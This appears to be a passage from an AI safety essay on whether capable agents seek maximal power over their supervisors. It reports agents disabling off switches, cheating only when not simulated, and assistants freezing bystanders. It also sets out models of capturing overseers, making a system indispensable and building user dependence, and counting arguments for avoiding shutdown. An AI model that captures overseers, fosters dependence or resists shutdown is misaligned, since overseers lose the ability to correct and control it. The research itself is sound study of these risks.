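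All this applies only to an agent that can remove its supervisor at will. If the agent's attempt would fail a quarter of the time, the supervisor can still constrain it, though less effectively. If removal works only when the agent moves first, a supervisor who acts first can still stop the agent.

### What the model leaves out

The model has one supervisor, but many agents answer to several people. Suppose two supervisors each permit four outcomes and agree on two of them. If either can veto an outcome, the agent can reach two outcomes and has a POWER of 0.67. If permission from either is enough, it can reach six and has a POWER of 0.86. When both have a veto, removing one supervisor lets the agent reach four outcomes and raises its POWER to 0.80, so the agent might gain by helping one supervisor get rid of the other.

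Helping one person can also harm another unintentionally. Besides the trapped bystander described earlier, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* includes simulations where the assistant can freeze a bystander in place. Assistants that maximized the user's control over future states had less incentive to freeze the bystander, because they modeled the bystander as moving at random and could plan around those movements.

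The model also assumes that the agent knows how its supervisor would respond and chooses the best available option, but trained agents may do neither. Langlois and Everitt trained agents on a small grid where a supervisor might stop them on the way to a goal unless they first disabled an off switch. Agents trained with evolution strategies, which favor the policies that earn the most reward, learned to disable the switch. Agents trained with Q-learning did not, because Q-learning estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the agent will be free to take the best action next. It therefore finds the policy that would be best if nobody intervened.

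That blindness was a disadvantage in another grid, where a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random. The Q-learning agents drank it, while the agents trained with evolution strategies avoided it.

In a third environment, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it do a real task and aborted the task if the agent cheated in the simulation. Q-learning agents cheated in both settings, and the supervisor caught them. Agents trained with evolution strategies behaved well in the simulation and cheated on the real task. The nine-outcome model cannot represent this behavior, because its supervisor responds only to the outcome the agent tries to reach.

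The agent in the model moves only once, and its supervisor's list of permitted outcomes never changes. In a longer relationship, the supervisor might notice that the agent is gaining the ability to remove them and shut it down first. Saklakov argues that if both sides are rational and know each other's incentives, there is no stable peace when the agent would lose nothing by confrontation, and one side will strike. This shared knowledge is a strong assumption, since a supervisor often cannot tell what an agent would gain. But even if the supervisor has only a 50% chance of catching the agent's preparations and shutting it down, seeking the standing ability to remove the supervisor gives an expected POWER of about 0.71, compared with 0.80 for leaving them alone. A supervisor who comes to trust the agent might also lengthen the list. Going from four outcomes to six would raise the agent's POWER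 to 0.86 without any attempt to remove the supervisor.

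## When one party's power is another's loss

A supervisor who permits an agent six outcomes instead of four gives it more power and can still stop it as easily as before, so nobody loses power. Power is rivalrous when one party can have more only if another has less, and the argument about supervisors depends on how often this is the case.

### Pizza toppings and thrones

Tarsney gives an example in which everyone can have absolute power at once. Several friends who all like mushrooms and green peppers are ordering a pizza. They are so meek that if any one of them asked for other toppings, the rest would go along. Each friend can therefore bring about any possible order with certainty.

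Each friend has this power because the others would accept any request, not because they share a taste. If they still wanted mushrooms and green peppers but would refuse anything else, each would get the pizza they wanted, but none of them could get anchovies. They would then lack absolute power, which includes the ability to bring about outcomes that the agent doesn't want. If the friends had different tastes but were just as willing to defer, any one of them could still get any pizza by asking. Two friends who insisted on different toppings at the same time could not both succeed, but they would no longer be deferring to each other.

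Tarsney suggests that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. One agent then has the power to get its way only if the others lack the power to stop it, so an agent that seeks power will also seek to disempower others to some extent. He leaves the exact conditions to future work.

Turner's example of Ogre and Giant fits this description. The two agents have identical reward functions, but they are rivals because each gets reward only for its own power, just as two agents who each want to drink as much coffee as possible will compete for it. Most goals that Ogre might have require resources, which Giant would keep Ogre from using in order to protect its own power. Ogre could therefore gain power by deposing Giant, and Turner concludes that they can't both be king.

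The difference is that the friends would give way to each other, whereas Giant would not give way to Ogre. If Giant would hand over anything Ogre asked for, Ogre could have maximal power while Giant stayed on the throne. Scarce resources don't explain the difference, because the friends also have only one pizza to order.

Scarcity matters more for gains that fall short of the maximum. If Ogre and Giant lived on separate islands, each with plenty of resources, either could gain power for a long time without reducing the other's. But neither would have absolute power, since neither could decide what happened on the other's island. Turner likewise expected that power-seeking agents might take a while to come into conflict.

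A chess robot and its owner can be in the same position as the friends. If the robot obeys every order and the owner grants every request, each of them can bring about anything the two can achieve together. Their power becomes rivalrous once the owner would refuse some request, because the robot can then be certain of getting that outcome only if the owner can't prevent it.

In these examples, power is measured by how others would actually respond. A stricter measure counts only what someone can guarantee regardless of what others do. By that measure, none of the friends has any power over the toppings, because any of the others could object. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies a similar measure to people who take advice from an AI system. For each possible goal, it defines a person's power as the best result they can guarantee even if the adviser sends the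 most damaging messages it can. By this measure, an adviser that becomes more persuasive can reduce a person's power even if it would only use its influence to help. A worst-case measure therefore makes power look more rivalrous than a measure based on actual responses does.

### Games with a fixed total

Stavrianos proved a version of Turner's claim for constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. In these games, anything one player wins comes from the others. POWER here is again the best a player could do on average if the others kept their current strategies. Stavrianos showed that

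POWER of player 1 + POWER of player 2 + … ≥ c

and that the two sides are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The proof is short. Each player's POWER is at least the reward it expects from its current strategy, and those expected rewards add up to c. If some player could do better by switching, the sum of POWER exceeds c by the amount of that missed opportunity.

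Suppose a robot hides the key to its off switch in one of two drawers, and its owner has time to open only one. (This game is an original illustration.) The owner gets a reward of 1 for finding the key. Otherwise the robot gets the reward, so c is 1. If the robot always uses the left drawer and the owner always opens the right one, the robot's POWER is 1 because it wins every time. The owner's POWER is also 1 because the owner could win every time by switching to the left drawer. Their POWER values add up to 2, although only one of them can win. In the Nash equilibrium, each picks a drawer at random with equal probability and has a POWER of 1/2.

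Stavrianos makes the same point with a chess game between two beginners. Each has the power to win, since perfect play would easily beat the moves the other will make.

As players improve, this shared surplus disappears. Suppose the owner already chooses at random, but the robot uses the left drawer 70% of the time. The robot's POWER is 0.5. The owner's is 0.7, because the owner could find the key 70% of the time by always opening the left drawer. If the robot learns to use both drawers equally, the owner's POWER falls to 0.5 because the robot no longer makes a mistake that the owner could exploit. The robot's POWER stays at 0.5. Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them.

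When both sides already play well, the robot can gain POWER only if the game changes. If the robot gets a third drawer, the owner finds the key only a third of the time. The robot's POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the owner's falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The gain and the loss are equal, as they must be whenever c stays the same and both sides are in equilibrium.

But few supervisors and agents have completely opposed interests. The chess robot and its owner may both benefit when the robot wins prize money. At the opposite extreme from constant-sum games, all players have identical rewards. Stavrianos suspected that in this case all players can simultaneously have as much POWER as the others' behavior could give them. A follow-up project, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats the two extremes as limiting cases of a more general, hypothesized relationship in which power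 is scarcer the less the players' goals agree.

### Experiments with partly shared goals

A series of simulations by Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, explored the ground between these extremes. The last installment was Harris and Suo (2022), *Instrumental convergence*. In the simulations, a "human" and an "AI" move around a grid at the same time. Every pair of positions has a reward for each of them, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The procedure has three steps:

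1. The human learns an optimal policy for each of many randomly drawn goals while the AI moves at random.
2. The human's policies stay fixed, and the AI learns the best response to them for each of its own goals.
3. For every pair of positions, the software calculates how much POWER each party has, averaged over the pairs of goals.

Harris later released the software as an open-source toolkit called POWERplay. The order of the steps reflects an assumption that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do, so the human never adapts to the trained AI. The human's POWER in these experiments therefore measures how well its old habits work in a world the AI now dominates, and a human who could adapt might do better.

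Harris varied how often the two parties had the same goal and then measured the correlation between their POWER across all pairs of positions. A positive correlation means positions that are good for the AI tend to be good for the human too, and a negative one means they tend to be bad for the human. On a three-by-three grid, identical goals gave a correlation of 1. The human even had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the center and the human was in a corner (0.921) than when they swapped places (0.914), because the AI could make better use of the center on the human's behalf.

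When the parties' goals were independent, so that knowing one party's goal gave no information about the other's, the correlation in their POWER was about −0.5. Harris then gave the parties identical goals with some probability and independent goals the rest of the time. The correlation rose to zero only when the probability of identical goals reached about 0.2. In this setting, parties with unrelated goals were therefore still rivals, and it took some agreement between their goals to offset the rivalry.

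Harris and Suo repeated the experiment with independent goals in a maze of 31 squares. They varied how much the parties cared about later rewards and whether both could occupy the same square at once. The table gives the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's.

| Planning horizon | Parties can share a square | Parties cannot share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
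| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

With a short horizon, the ban on sharing squares made the parties less opposed. Each had fewer moves when next to the other, so both had reason to keep their distance. With a long horizon, the ban made them more opposed, because the AI could now block the human's way out of a dead-end corridor. The AI had the most POWER exactly when the human was in a square where it could be trapped. Evidence of this blocking option appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9, which surprised the researchers.

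The negative correlations are due in large part to how the experiments assign rewards. Each reward depends on both parties' positions, so every move by the AI changes the rewards available to the human, even in the version where the two can share squares. In that version, the correlation would have been zero if each party's reward had depended only on its own position, because the AI's location would not have affected the human. The parties' goals were unrelated but concerned the same facts about the world, and neither party would defer to the other about those facts, which is close to Tarsney's condition for rivalry.

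A correlation also doesn't measure how much the human loses. In one comparison from the maze, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction, where it had more choices. Harris describes the results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, far short of a comprehensive study.

### What people could lose

A drop from 0.680 to 0.653 is also very different from what most people mean by the disempowerment of humanity. Bales connects the two kinds of loss by distinguishing *power to* from *power over*.

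"Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things. One person can gain it without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients also gain power to do things because they are healthier. "Power over" is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. It doesn't always disempower them, since a basketball coach can direct a team with the players' consent and for their benefit. But Bales calls illegitimate power over someone "domination", which is always a loss for the dominated party.

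The instrumental convergence thesis, that some means serve most goals, concerns power to do things, not power over people. According to Bales, this is why it is a mistake to argue that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and power always comes at someone's expense. That argument mixes the two senses of "power". To repair it, one would have to show either that AI systems will dominate people or that the ways they acquire and use power to do things will leave people with less of that power.

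A supervisor's check on an agent is a form of power over it. Escaping the check ends that power but doesn't necessarily give the agent any power over the supervisor. For example, a chess robot could escape its owner's control with little more than a hidden battery, and the owner's daily life might go on as before.

Bales considers three larger losses, and each requires more.

*Domination.* AI systems might seek control over people to use their labor, or to stop them from shutting the systems down or building rivals. If such systems ran armies and economies, they would plausibly be able to dominate people even if they never did so. Active domination would require them to be strong enough to control people but still have something to gain from human work or to fear from human resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and is unsure that it exists. AI systems would also have the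 most reason to dominate people if force worked better than trade. But force invites retaliation, possibly with the help of other AI systems, so an AI system might do better by hiring people than by coercing them.

*Incapacitation* means that people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. An AI system could cause this by taking resources, without controlling anyone or treating people as a threat, so incapacitation doesn't require the Goldilocks zone. But a system with modest goals would need only modest resources. Large-scale incapacitation becomes plausible if a system has goals that extend over long periods and vast scales, for which more is always better, and if it can seize almost everything.

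*Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the course of civilization. Bales describes a case in which people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. People could still live well and run their own societies, but would have no say in most of what civilization became. This, too, requires AI systems with very ambitious goals and enormous power.

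Bales concludes that people would lose this much only if AI systems gained extreme power, and he regards the arguments for expecting that as speculative. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. This doesn't count against the narrower claim that an agent with absolute power has escaped its supervisor, but it does mean that one agent's escape is weak evidence that humanity as a whole will lose power.

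### Losses to an assistant's bystanders

Bales mostly considers AI systems that gain power for themselves. An assistant can also shift power from one person to another. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) began with caregiving, where a helper may want to increase someone's independence without knowing their particular goals. An assistant can do this by maximizing the person's empowerment, meaning their control over their surroundings. Earlier studies of this approach looked at one assistant and one person. The paper showed that when other people are present, empowering one person can disempower another.

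The trapped and frozen bystanders described earlier come from the full study, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. It tested assistants on 400 randomly generated 5×5 grids, 100 for each of four levels of ability. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each earned a point for reaching a goal square, which then moved. Boxes blocked their way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind was rewarded for helping the bystander.

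The researchers measured empowerment as the information that a person's actual choices carry about the state of the grid three steps later, summed over a run. They counted a bystander as disempowered if this total was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. The table gives the share of grids where that happened.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
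|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The most capable assistants did the least harm with one objective and the most with the other. The researchers suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. But an assistant focused on the user's goal may treat the bystander's movements as interference and freeze the bystander. For the two weaker kinds of assistant, the differences between the objectives were not statistically significant.

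Some of the harm came from clumsiness. In one grid, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed some toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the assistant arranged boxes into a narrow passage and waited inside it, blocking the way.

The study also includes a theorem about when such effects add up to a net loss. It concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with what a random assistant would achieve. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than the random one would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. The bystander then loses overall unless the assistant's other actions restore at least 2 bits. The theorem therefore depends on how often the assistant takes such actions, not just on whether they are available.

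These percentages use an assistant that acts at random as the baseline. A random assistant sometimes moves a box out of a bystander's way by accident, as it might for the bystander trapped in a corner. A trained assistant that leaves the box alone then counts as disempowering the bystander, though it has taken nothing away. The rates could be different if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing. The percentages also measure how often bystanders lose power, not how much they lose.

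As a possible remedy, the researchers trained assistants to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 106 grids where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these grids and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

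### When an agent's gain costs its supervisor

When an agent can bring about an outcome its supervisor opposes, more power for the agent over that outcome necessarily means less for the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor would do everything possible to block the outcome, and the agent can still achieve it with probability 0.99. The supervisor's efforts can then succeed at most 1% of the time. If the probability is 1, the supervisor has no effective check on that outcome. This holds whether or not resources are scarce, and even if the two agree about everything else.

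For smaller gains, whether the owner loses power depends on where the robot's additional power comes from. Faster hardware may let the robot win more games without making it harder to unplug, in which case the owner loses nothing. A third drawer for the key gives the robot power directly at the owner's expense. Extra money or electricity for the robot harms the owner only if the owner needed the same supply or the robot uses it to evade control.

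Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people's power rises along with its own. Both can rise even after the supervisor can no longer restrain the robot. For example, a robot might make its owner healthy and rich, and so able to do far more than before, while ensuring that nobody could ever unplug it.

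## Ways a supervisor's check can end without removal

An owner can lose control of a chess robot even if they can still easily reach the plug. They might not know what the robot is doing, might lose too much by switching it off, or might have freely agreed to leave it alone. If an agent can reach maximal power in any of these ways, then maximal power does not require removal.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out what a working check requires. Their running example is a future chatbot whose training rewards the time a person spends talking to it. The person controls whether it shuts down if three conditions hold:

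- *Obedience:* the chatbot shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
- *Vigilance:* the person tells it to shut down whenever, given how it actually behaves, they would be better off if it stopped.
- *Caution:* shutting it down would not itself harm the person.

Carey and Everitt proved that an agent that ensures obedience, vigilance, and caution will, on average, do the person supervising it no net harm. Removal violates obedience, capture violates vigilance, and dependence violates caution.

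### Four ways to lose a check

Removal leaves no effective check, whether the robot locks its owner out or hides a battery, so "disempowered" is plainly the right word.

Capture is a less clear case of disempowerment because the owner can still unplug the robot. But an owner who doesn't know that the robot has stolen computers can't deliberately act to stop the theft. That owner has lost the check on theft, while perhaps keeping it on everything else, so "disempowered" still applies even though the owner may feel fully in control.

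A check can also become ineffective without any deception by the agent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes overseers who approve decisions without really examining them because they work too fast, cannot see the underlying data, or belong to institutions that reward speed over verification. In these cases the institution is at fault, and the agent has not captured anyone.

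Under dependence, the supervisor knows what the agent is doing and can stop it, but would lose too much by doing so. Suppose unplugging the robot costs its owner $50 in lost prize money. The owner would unplug it to prevent $200 of damage. If the robot later runs the owner's business and nobody else knows how, unplugging it might cost $10,000, and the owner would tolerate any smaller damage. The owner would still unplug it to prevent worse damage, so the owner is only partly disempowered. Carey and Everitt added the caution condition because an obedient agent with a vigilant supervisor could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

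Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the same problem in organizations. An organization may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it. They argue that the test is whether people could reverse the arrangement in practice. Fallback systems and staff who retain their skills make reversal easier. They say dependence becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

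A supervisor's check can end without anyone planning it. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), companies could hand over authority to AI through many small decisions, each of which saves time or money, until people lack the skills to take it back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could stay wealthy while this happens, so economic growth might hide their declining influence over how the economy uses its resources.

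An informed supervisor may also hand over authority freely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, notes that deference is not in itself disempowering, since adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority. The risk of harm is greater when they do so without informed consent or adequate safeguards. An owner who lets the robot manage itself but can cancel the arrangement at any time keeps an effective check. An owner who gives up the key for good is "disempowered" only in the broad sense that the check has ended. The word usually suggests that someone did this to the owner, so "abdicated" would be more accurate. If the robot misled the owner into agreeing, the case is one of capture.

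### The cost of a possible override

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) examines why an agent might have reason to weaken a check and how it would choose among ways to do so. Clark divides a supervisor's power into capacity (whether an override exists and someone can use it) and propensity (how likely they are to use it). Removal reduces capacity, while capture and dependence reduce propensity.

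The argument starts from a discount. Let X* be the agent's expected success if nobody ever overrides it, v the probability of an override, and L the average loss from one. The agent's expected success is then

X* − vL

If X* is 100, v is 0.1 and L is 60, the discount vL is 6 and the agent expects to score 94. Halving the probability of an override would raise the expected score to 97. The same reasoning applies to any goal that takes time and requires the agent to keep operating with that goal unchanged.

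The agent must also regard its goal as "settled", which for Clark means it expects that overrides won't teach it anything about the goal or correct its mistakes in pursuing it. Clark concedes that these conditions make the claim "nearly analytic", or close to true by definition.

Clark also tested whether current AI models would reach this conclusion from the premises alone. Eight models from different developers each answered about ten times, without seeing the paper's vocabulary. Six of the eight concluded in most of their answers that possible overrides lower an agent's expected success whatever its goal, and that the agent therefore has a reason to make them less likely or less damaging. In an earlier pilot, three models did not draw the second conclusion because the premises described the override as outside the agent's control. The experiment tested what models can infer, which may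 differ from what they would do.

### Why a goal of human welfare does not protect the check

An agent whose goal is human welfare cannot succeed by destroying humanity, because no welfare would remain. (A goal of minimizing suffering differs, since a world without people would satisfy it.) But the agent can make an override less likely without reducing anyone's welfare, so Clark argues that the welfare goal gives it no reason not to. The agent could even have a reason to do so, because overseers sometimes intervene over legal liability, competition or political pressure, which may have little to do with welfare. People might end up well cared for and still formally hold a veto, but never use it.

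Good behavior also makes an override less likely, which Clark calls trust. The owner can still intervene, but sees the robot's conduct accurately and decides to leave it alone. Under capture, the owner holds back because the robot has distorted what they know or limited their options. Trust and capture can look identical from outside, and an agent that aims only at welfare has no reason to prefer trust. Trust also requires supervisors who can evaluate the agent's work. If the work becomes too complicated for them, they can no longer make an informed decision not to intervene.

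Carey and Everitt describe an extreme case in which a chatbot manipulates its user and does the opposite of what they ask, but has enough information about their preferences to shut down whenever that is best for them. The user gets good results but has no control. If the user began to care about being obeyed, the results would no longer be good for them.

### Comparing the prices of different routes

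Clark compares the agent's options by their expected gain over simply accepting the risk of an override:

gain = qr − c − p(L′ − d)

- q is the probability that an attempt works, and r is how much of the discount it would recover.
- c is the cost of the attempt.
- p is the probability that it provokes an override that would not otherwise have happened, and L′ is the loss from that override.
- d is the original discount, vL.

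In the example with a discount of 6, suppose the agent loses 0.5 points by trying to influence the overseers, has a 50% chance of recovering 4 points, and would lose 60 points if the attempt provoked an override. If the chance of provoking an override is 1%, the expected gain is 2 − 0.5 − 0.54 = 0.96 points. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 3.9 points, so the agent does better to comply.

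An agent that removed all of humanity would also lose everything people supply. If that loss came to 20 points, the agent would end up 14 points worse off even if removal required no resources and was certain to succeed. The prospect of this loss does little to protect a small group of overseers, since everyone else could keep supplying what the agent needs.

Clark points to companies, which almost never overthrow their regulators but often lobby them or become too big to fail. But the formula covers only a single decision, so it misses plans that unfold in stages. Clark does not predict which option would win because nobody has measured these quantities for real agents.

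### Why capturing a few overseers costs so little

For an agent that pursues human welfare, capture has another drawback, which is that manipulation may make the overseers' own lives worse. Clark's central result is that this loss can be very small. Suppose a jurisdiction has 10,000 people, 200 of whom oversee the agent, and each person's welfare counts for 1 point. Suppose also that capturing the overseers would gain the agent 500 points after all other losses. If manipulation destroyed half of each overseer's welfare, the loss would be 100 points, and the agent would still gain 400. Even if it destroyed all of their welfare, the loss would be only 200 points.

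In a larger population, the overseers' share is usually much smaller. Clark uses a rough figure of 20,000 people at the leading AI laboratories and their regulators, out of 8.1 billion worldwide. Their welfare is about 2.5 millionths of the total, so capture would be worthwhile if its net gain exceeded that share. About 8 million people, 400 times as many, would have to hold the veto to deter a capture that gained a thousandth of the total.

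The result assumes, among other things, that the goal adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight. If the goal gave priority to the worst off, or forbade the agent from ever violating the overseers' autonomy, harm to a single overseer might be enough to rule out capture.

For capture to be worthwhile, the harm must also be confined to the overseers. If each of the 10,000 residents lost 0.06 points by living under captured overseers, the total loss would be 600 points and capture would not be worthwhile. Clark also assumes that the most the agent could achieve equals the population's total welfare, and that capture is worthwhile before counting the harm. A well-behaved agent that nobody wants to override has almost nothing to gain from capture. Clark acknowledges that few philosophical theories of welfare fit these assumptions, but suggests that the simpler measures developers use in training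 might.

An agent that expects correction to be valuable can have reason to leave its overseers alone. Suppose it believes that capturing them would gain 500 points, but would also harm them by 100 points and prevent corrections worth 450. Capture would then lose 50 points overall. The value of correction need not shrink as a share of the total when the population grows, because catching a mistake can benefit everyone. If corrections add more value than unhelpful overrides remove, the check is a net benefit rather than a discount, and the agent has a reason to keep it strong.

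An agent that is certain of its goal can still expect to benefit from correction if it thinks it might make mistakes in pursuing that goal. Uncertainty about the goal can have the same effect, as in the off-switch game. But correction becomes less valuable as an agent becomes more competent. An overconfident agent might capture overseers whose corrections it needed, and so do worse by its own standards.

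### Advice that people stop questioning

An adviser that can only talk seems to leave people in control, since they can always ignore it. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman of McGill University models how that freedom can erode. In each round, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance then changes:

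next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message encourages it. Flattering messages have a high η, and plain, helpful answers have an η of 0. Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone.

The adviser's reward is the user's approval, and users who rely on the adviser rate the same answer more highly. A message that builds dependence is slightly less useful, so it gets less approval now, but the added reliance raises approval later. Suppose such a message lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full reliance. Suppose also that full reliance would add 1 to approval in every round, and that reliance doesn't fade.

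Building dependence then benefits the adviser if the discount factor γ, the adviser's patience, is above 0.5. When γ is 0.55, the adviser's optimal policy is to send two messages that build dependence, raising ε from 0 to 0.19, and then stop. When γ is 0.9, it is optimal to continue until ε is about 0.89, and when γ is 0.99, until about 0.99. A very patient adviser therefore ends up with almost as much power as an agent that acts directly.

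These results count against checking safety only once, before release. Developers might find that users barely rely on the adviser, but that reliance could then grow almost to 1 without any single message breaking the rules. A permanent cap on reliance is more effective. In Oberman's simplest example, a cap of 0.2 limits the person's loss to 20% of what they could guarantee alone.

Regularly resetting reliance to zero can remove the incentive to build it. If each dependence-building message closes only a hundredth of the gap and γ is 0.95, sending one in the first round loses 0.1 in reward and gains back about 0.097 over a 15-round session, or 0.102 over 16 rounds. The optimal policy therefore never builds dependence in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones. Neither a cap nor a reset undoes harm people have already suffered from following bad advice.

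Under Oberman's worst-case measure of power, a person can lose power even to an adviser that always recommends what they would have chosen anyway. If ε has reached 0.9 and the adviser then turns against them, they can count on making their own choice only 10% of the time. This counts as a loss of power however they came to rely on the adviser, whereas Clark's distinction between trust and capture depends on whether they relied on it because they saw its conduct accurately.

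The model is deliberately simple. In it, people either follow advice or ignore it, and cannot use it to form a better plan of their own. How much they rely on advice depends on how strongly messages encourage them to, regardless of whether the advice is good. The model also leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skills they no longer practice, which a reset would not restore.

### What maximal power requires

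Removal is not necessary for maximal power, but some alternatives may fall slightly short of it. A supervisor who depends on the agent would still accept a loss to prevent a bad enough outcome. Capture gives an agent absolute power only if it is certain to work for every outcome, which is difficult when many people with different views hold the veto. Clark leaves open how low the chance of an override could fall. In Oberman's example, even a very patient adviser stops just short of full reliance. Consent that a supervisor can withdraw gives the agent absolute power only while the supervisor would grant every request, as the friends ordering a pizza would. An irrevocable handover is not subject to this condition.

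The strongest defensible version of the claim is that if a supervisor would block some outcome, an agent lacks maximal power until the supervisor's effective check on that outcome ends. Removing the supervisor is one way to end the check. Others are capture, extreme dependence and an irrevocable handover. In the case of removal, the agent only needs to be able to remove the supervisor.

The objection that this version is true by definition is largely right. Maximal power includes the ability to bring about the outcome, and an effective check is someone else's ability to prevent it, so an agent cannot have maximal power while facing an effective check. The stronger claim that maximal power requires removing the supervisor is false.

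Even the weaker claim implies that a developer cannot build an agent that has absolute power and also answers to a supervisor who would block something, however good the engineering. A working off switch is also weak evidence of control, because testing it can confirm that the agent obeys but not that the supervisor is vigilant or cautious.

The definitions also don't specify whether a real supervisor would block anything, or how much an agent would have to give up to end the check in each way.

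## Whether capable agents would seek maximal power

A chess robot might leave its owner in control even if it could gain maximal power only by ending that control. The requirements for maximal power follow largely from definitions, but whether an agent would seek it depends on the agent's goals, its chances of success and how much it could lose. Researchers have studied this question mainly by proving theorems about large sets of possible goals and by trying to shut down AI models in experiments.

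### Counting the goals that favor staying on

Turner and colleagues base their theorems on a counting argument, which works on a very small map. A robot stands in a hallway and has three options:

- It can switch itself off permanently.
- It can enter the left room, which has two spots. It can stay at one of them but has to step away from the other after each visit.
- It can enter the right room, which also has two spots, and stay at either one.

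The robot can't leave a room once it has entered. We assume it cares only about its long-run average reward, so rewards along the way make no difference.

Suppose being off is worth 3, each spot on the left is worth 2, and each spot on the right is worth 1, so the robot does best to switch itself off. If we swap the reward for being off with the reward for one of the spots on the right, that spot is worth 3 and the robot does best to go right. Swapping with the other spot on the right has the same effect. Every reward function that favors shutdown has two such rearrangements, and no two of these functions produce the same one. So among all the ways of shuffling a set of rewards, at least twice as many favor the room on the right as favor shutdown.

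The exact shares depend on how the rewards are distributed. If the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, going right is optimal with probability 0.47, going left with probability 0.29 and switching off with probability 0.24. (These figures are an original calculation.) With more places to settle, shutdown is optimal for fewer reward functions. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, running into a ghost ends the game, while staying alive keeps thousands of other final states within reach.

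Turner and colleagues proved that agents of this type tend not to end up in any particular state, whether off or standing in the middle of a room. A robot can pass through the middle of a room and move on, but it can't come back from being off. It therefore tends to avoid the off state entirely, even though nothing in this argument makes shutdown bad in itself.

The result also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. If the robot cares only about its next reward, and all rewards come independently from the same distribution, it is as likely to go left as right. For agents that discount later rewards, the proof requires one option to contain a copy of everything the other offers, with the same timing. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to satisfy.

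Even under these assumptions, the option with more power is not always the better choice. In one of their examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with 2/3, but with uniform rewards, northeast is optimal for two-thirds of goals. Going north keeps one more final state within reach, but it is a detour for any agent that prefers one of the others.

In his 2022 doctoral thesis, Turner went much further than these theorems, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The theorems don't show how much control an agent would want over anyone else once it was safe from shutdown.

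### Agents that plan imperfectly

Real agents rarely find the best possible policy, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument doesn't require them to. They treat a decision procedure as a rule with adjustable settings, such as a reward function. The rule is "retargetable" if rearranging the settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to shutdown has n rearrangements that lead elsewhere, with no overlap between them, then at least n times as many settings lead elsewhere as lead to shutdown.

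Some very simple rules are retargetable. One such rule takes a number from one to six as its setting and chooses shutdown only if the number is one. It does no planning, but five of its six settings avoid shutdown. A rule that chooses shutdown under every setting is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to explain why the result may matter more as AI improves. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it go anywhere else. A later one, Go-Explore, explores well enough that changing which items earn points can change where the player ends up. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to retarget, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

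The prediction depends on whether the settings assign rewards to final outcomes or to immediate actions. Suppose the player has five possible moves and will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. If the settings reward final outcomes, climbing down is best under most of them, because survival makes many more outcomes available. But if they reward the first move, one of the four fatal moves is best under most of them. So the argument predicts survival only for agents whose settings redirect them among outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli regard agents that can be redirected only among immediate actions as less worrying, but also less useful. They add that their results don't apply to agents that can't be retargeted, and are no cause for concern if an agent shares human interests.

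### What training leaves open

Developers train agents to behave in certain ways rather than choosing their goals by shuffling rewards, and this training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the counting argument still works for the goals that remain.

Krakovna and Kramar start from the fact that different goals can produce the same behavior in training. In the game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is to get the coin therefore behaves identically to one whose goal is to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end. They call the set of goals that fit an agent's behavior in training the "training-compatible goal set".

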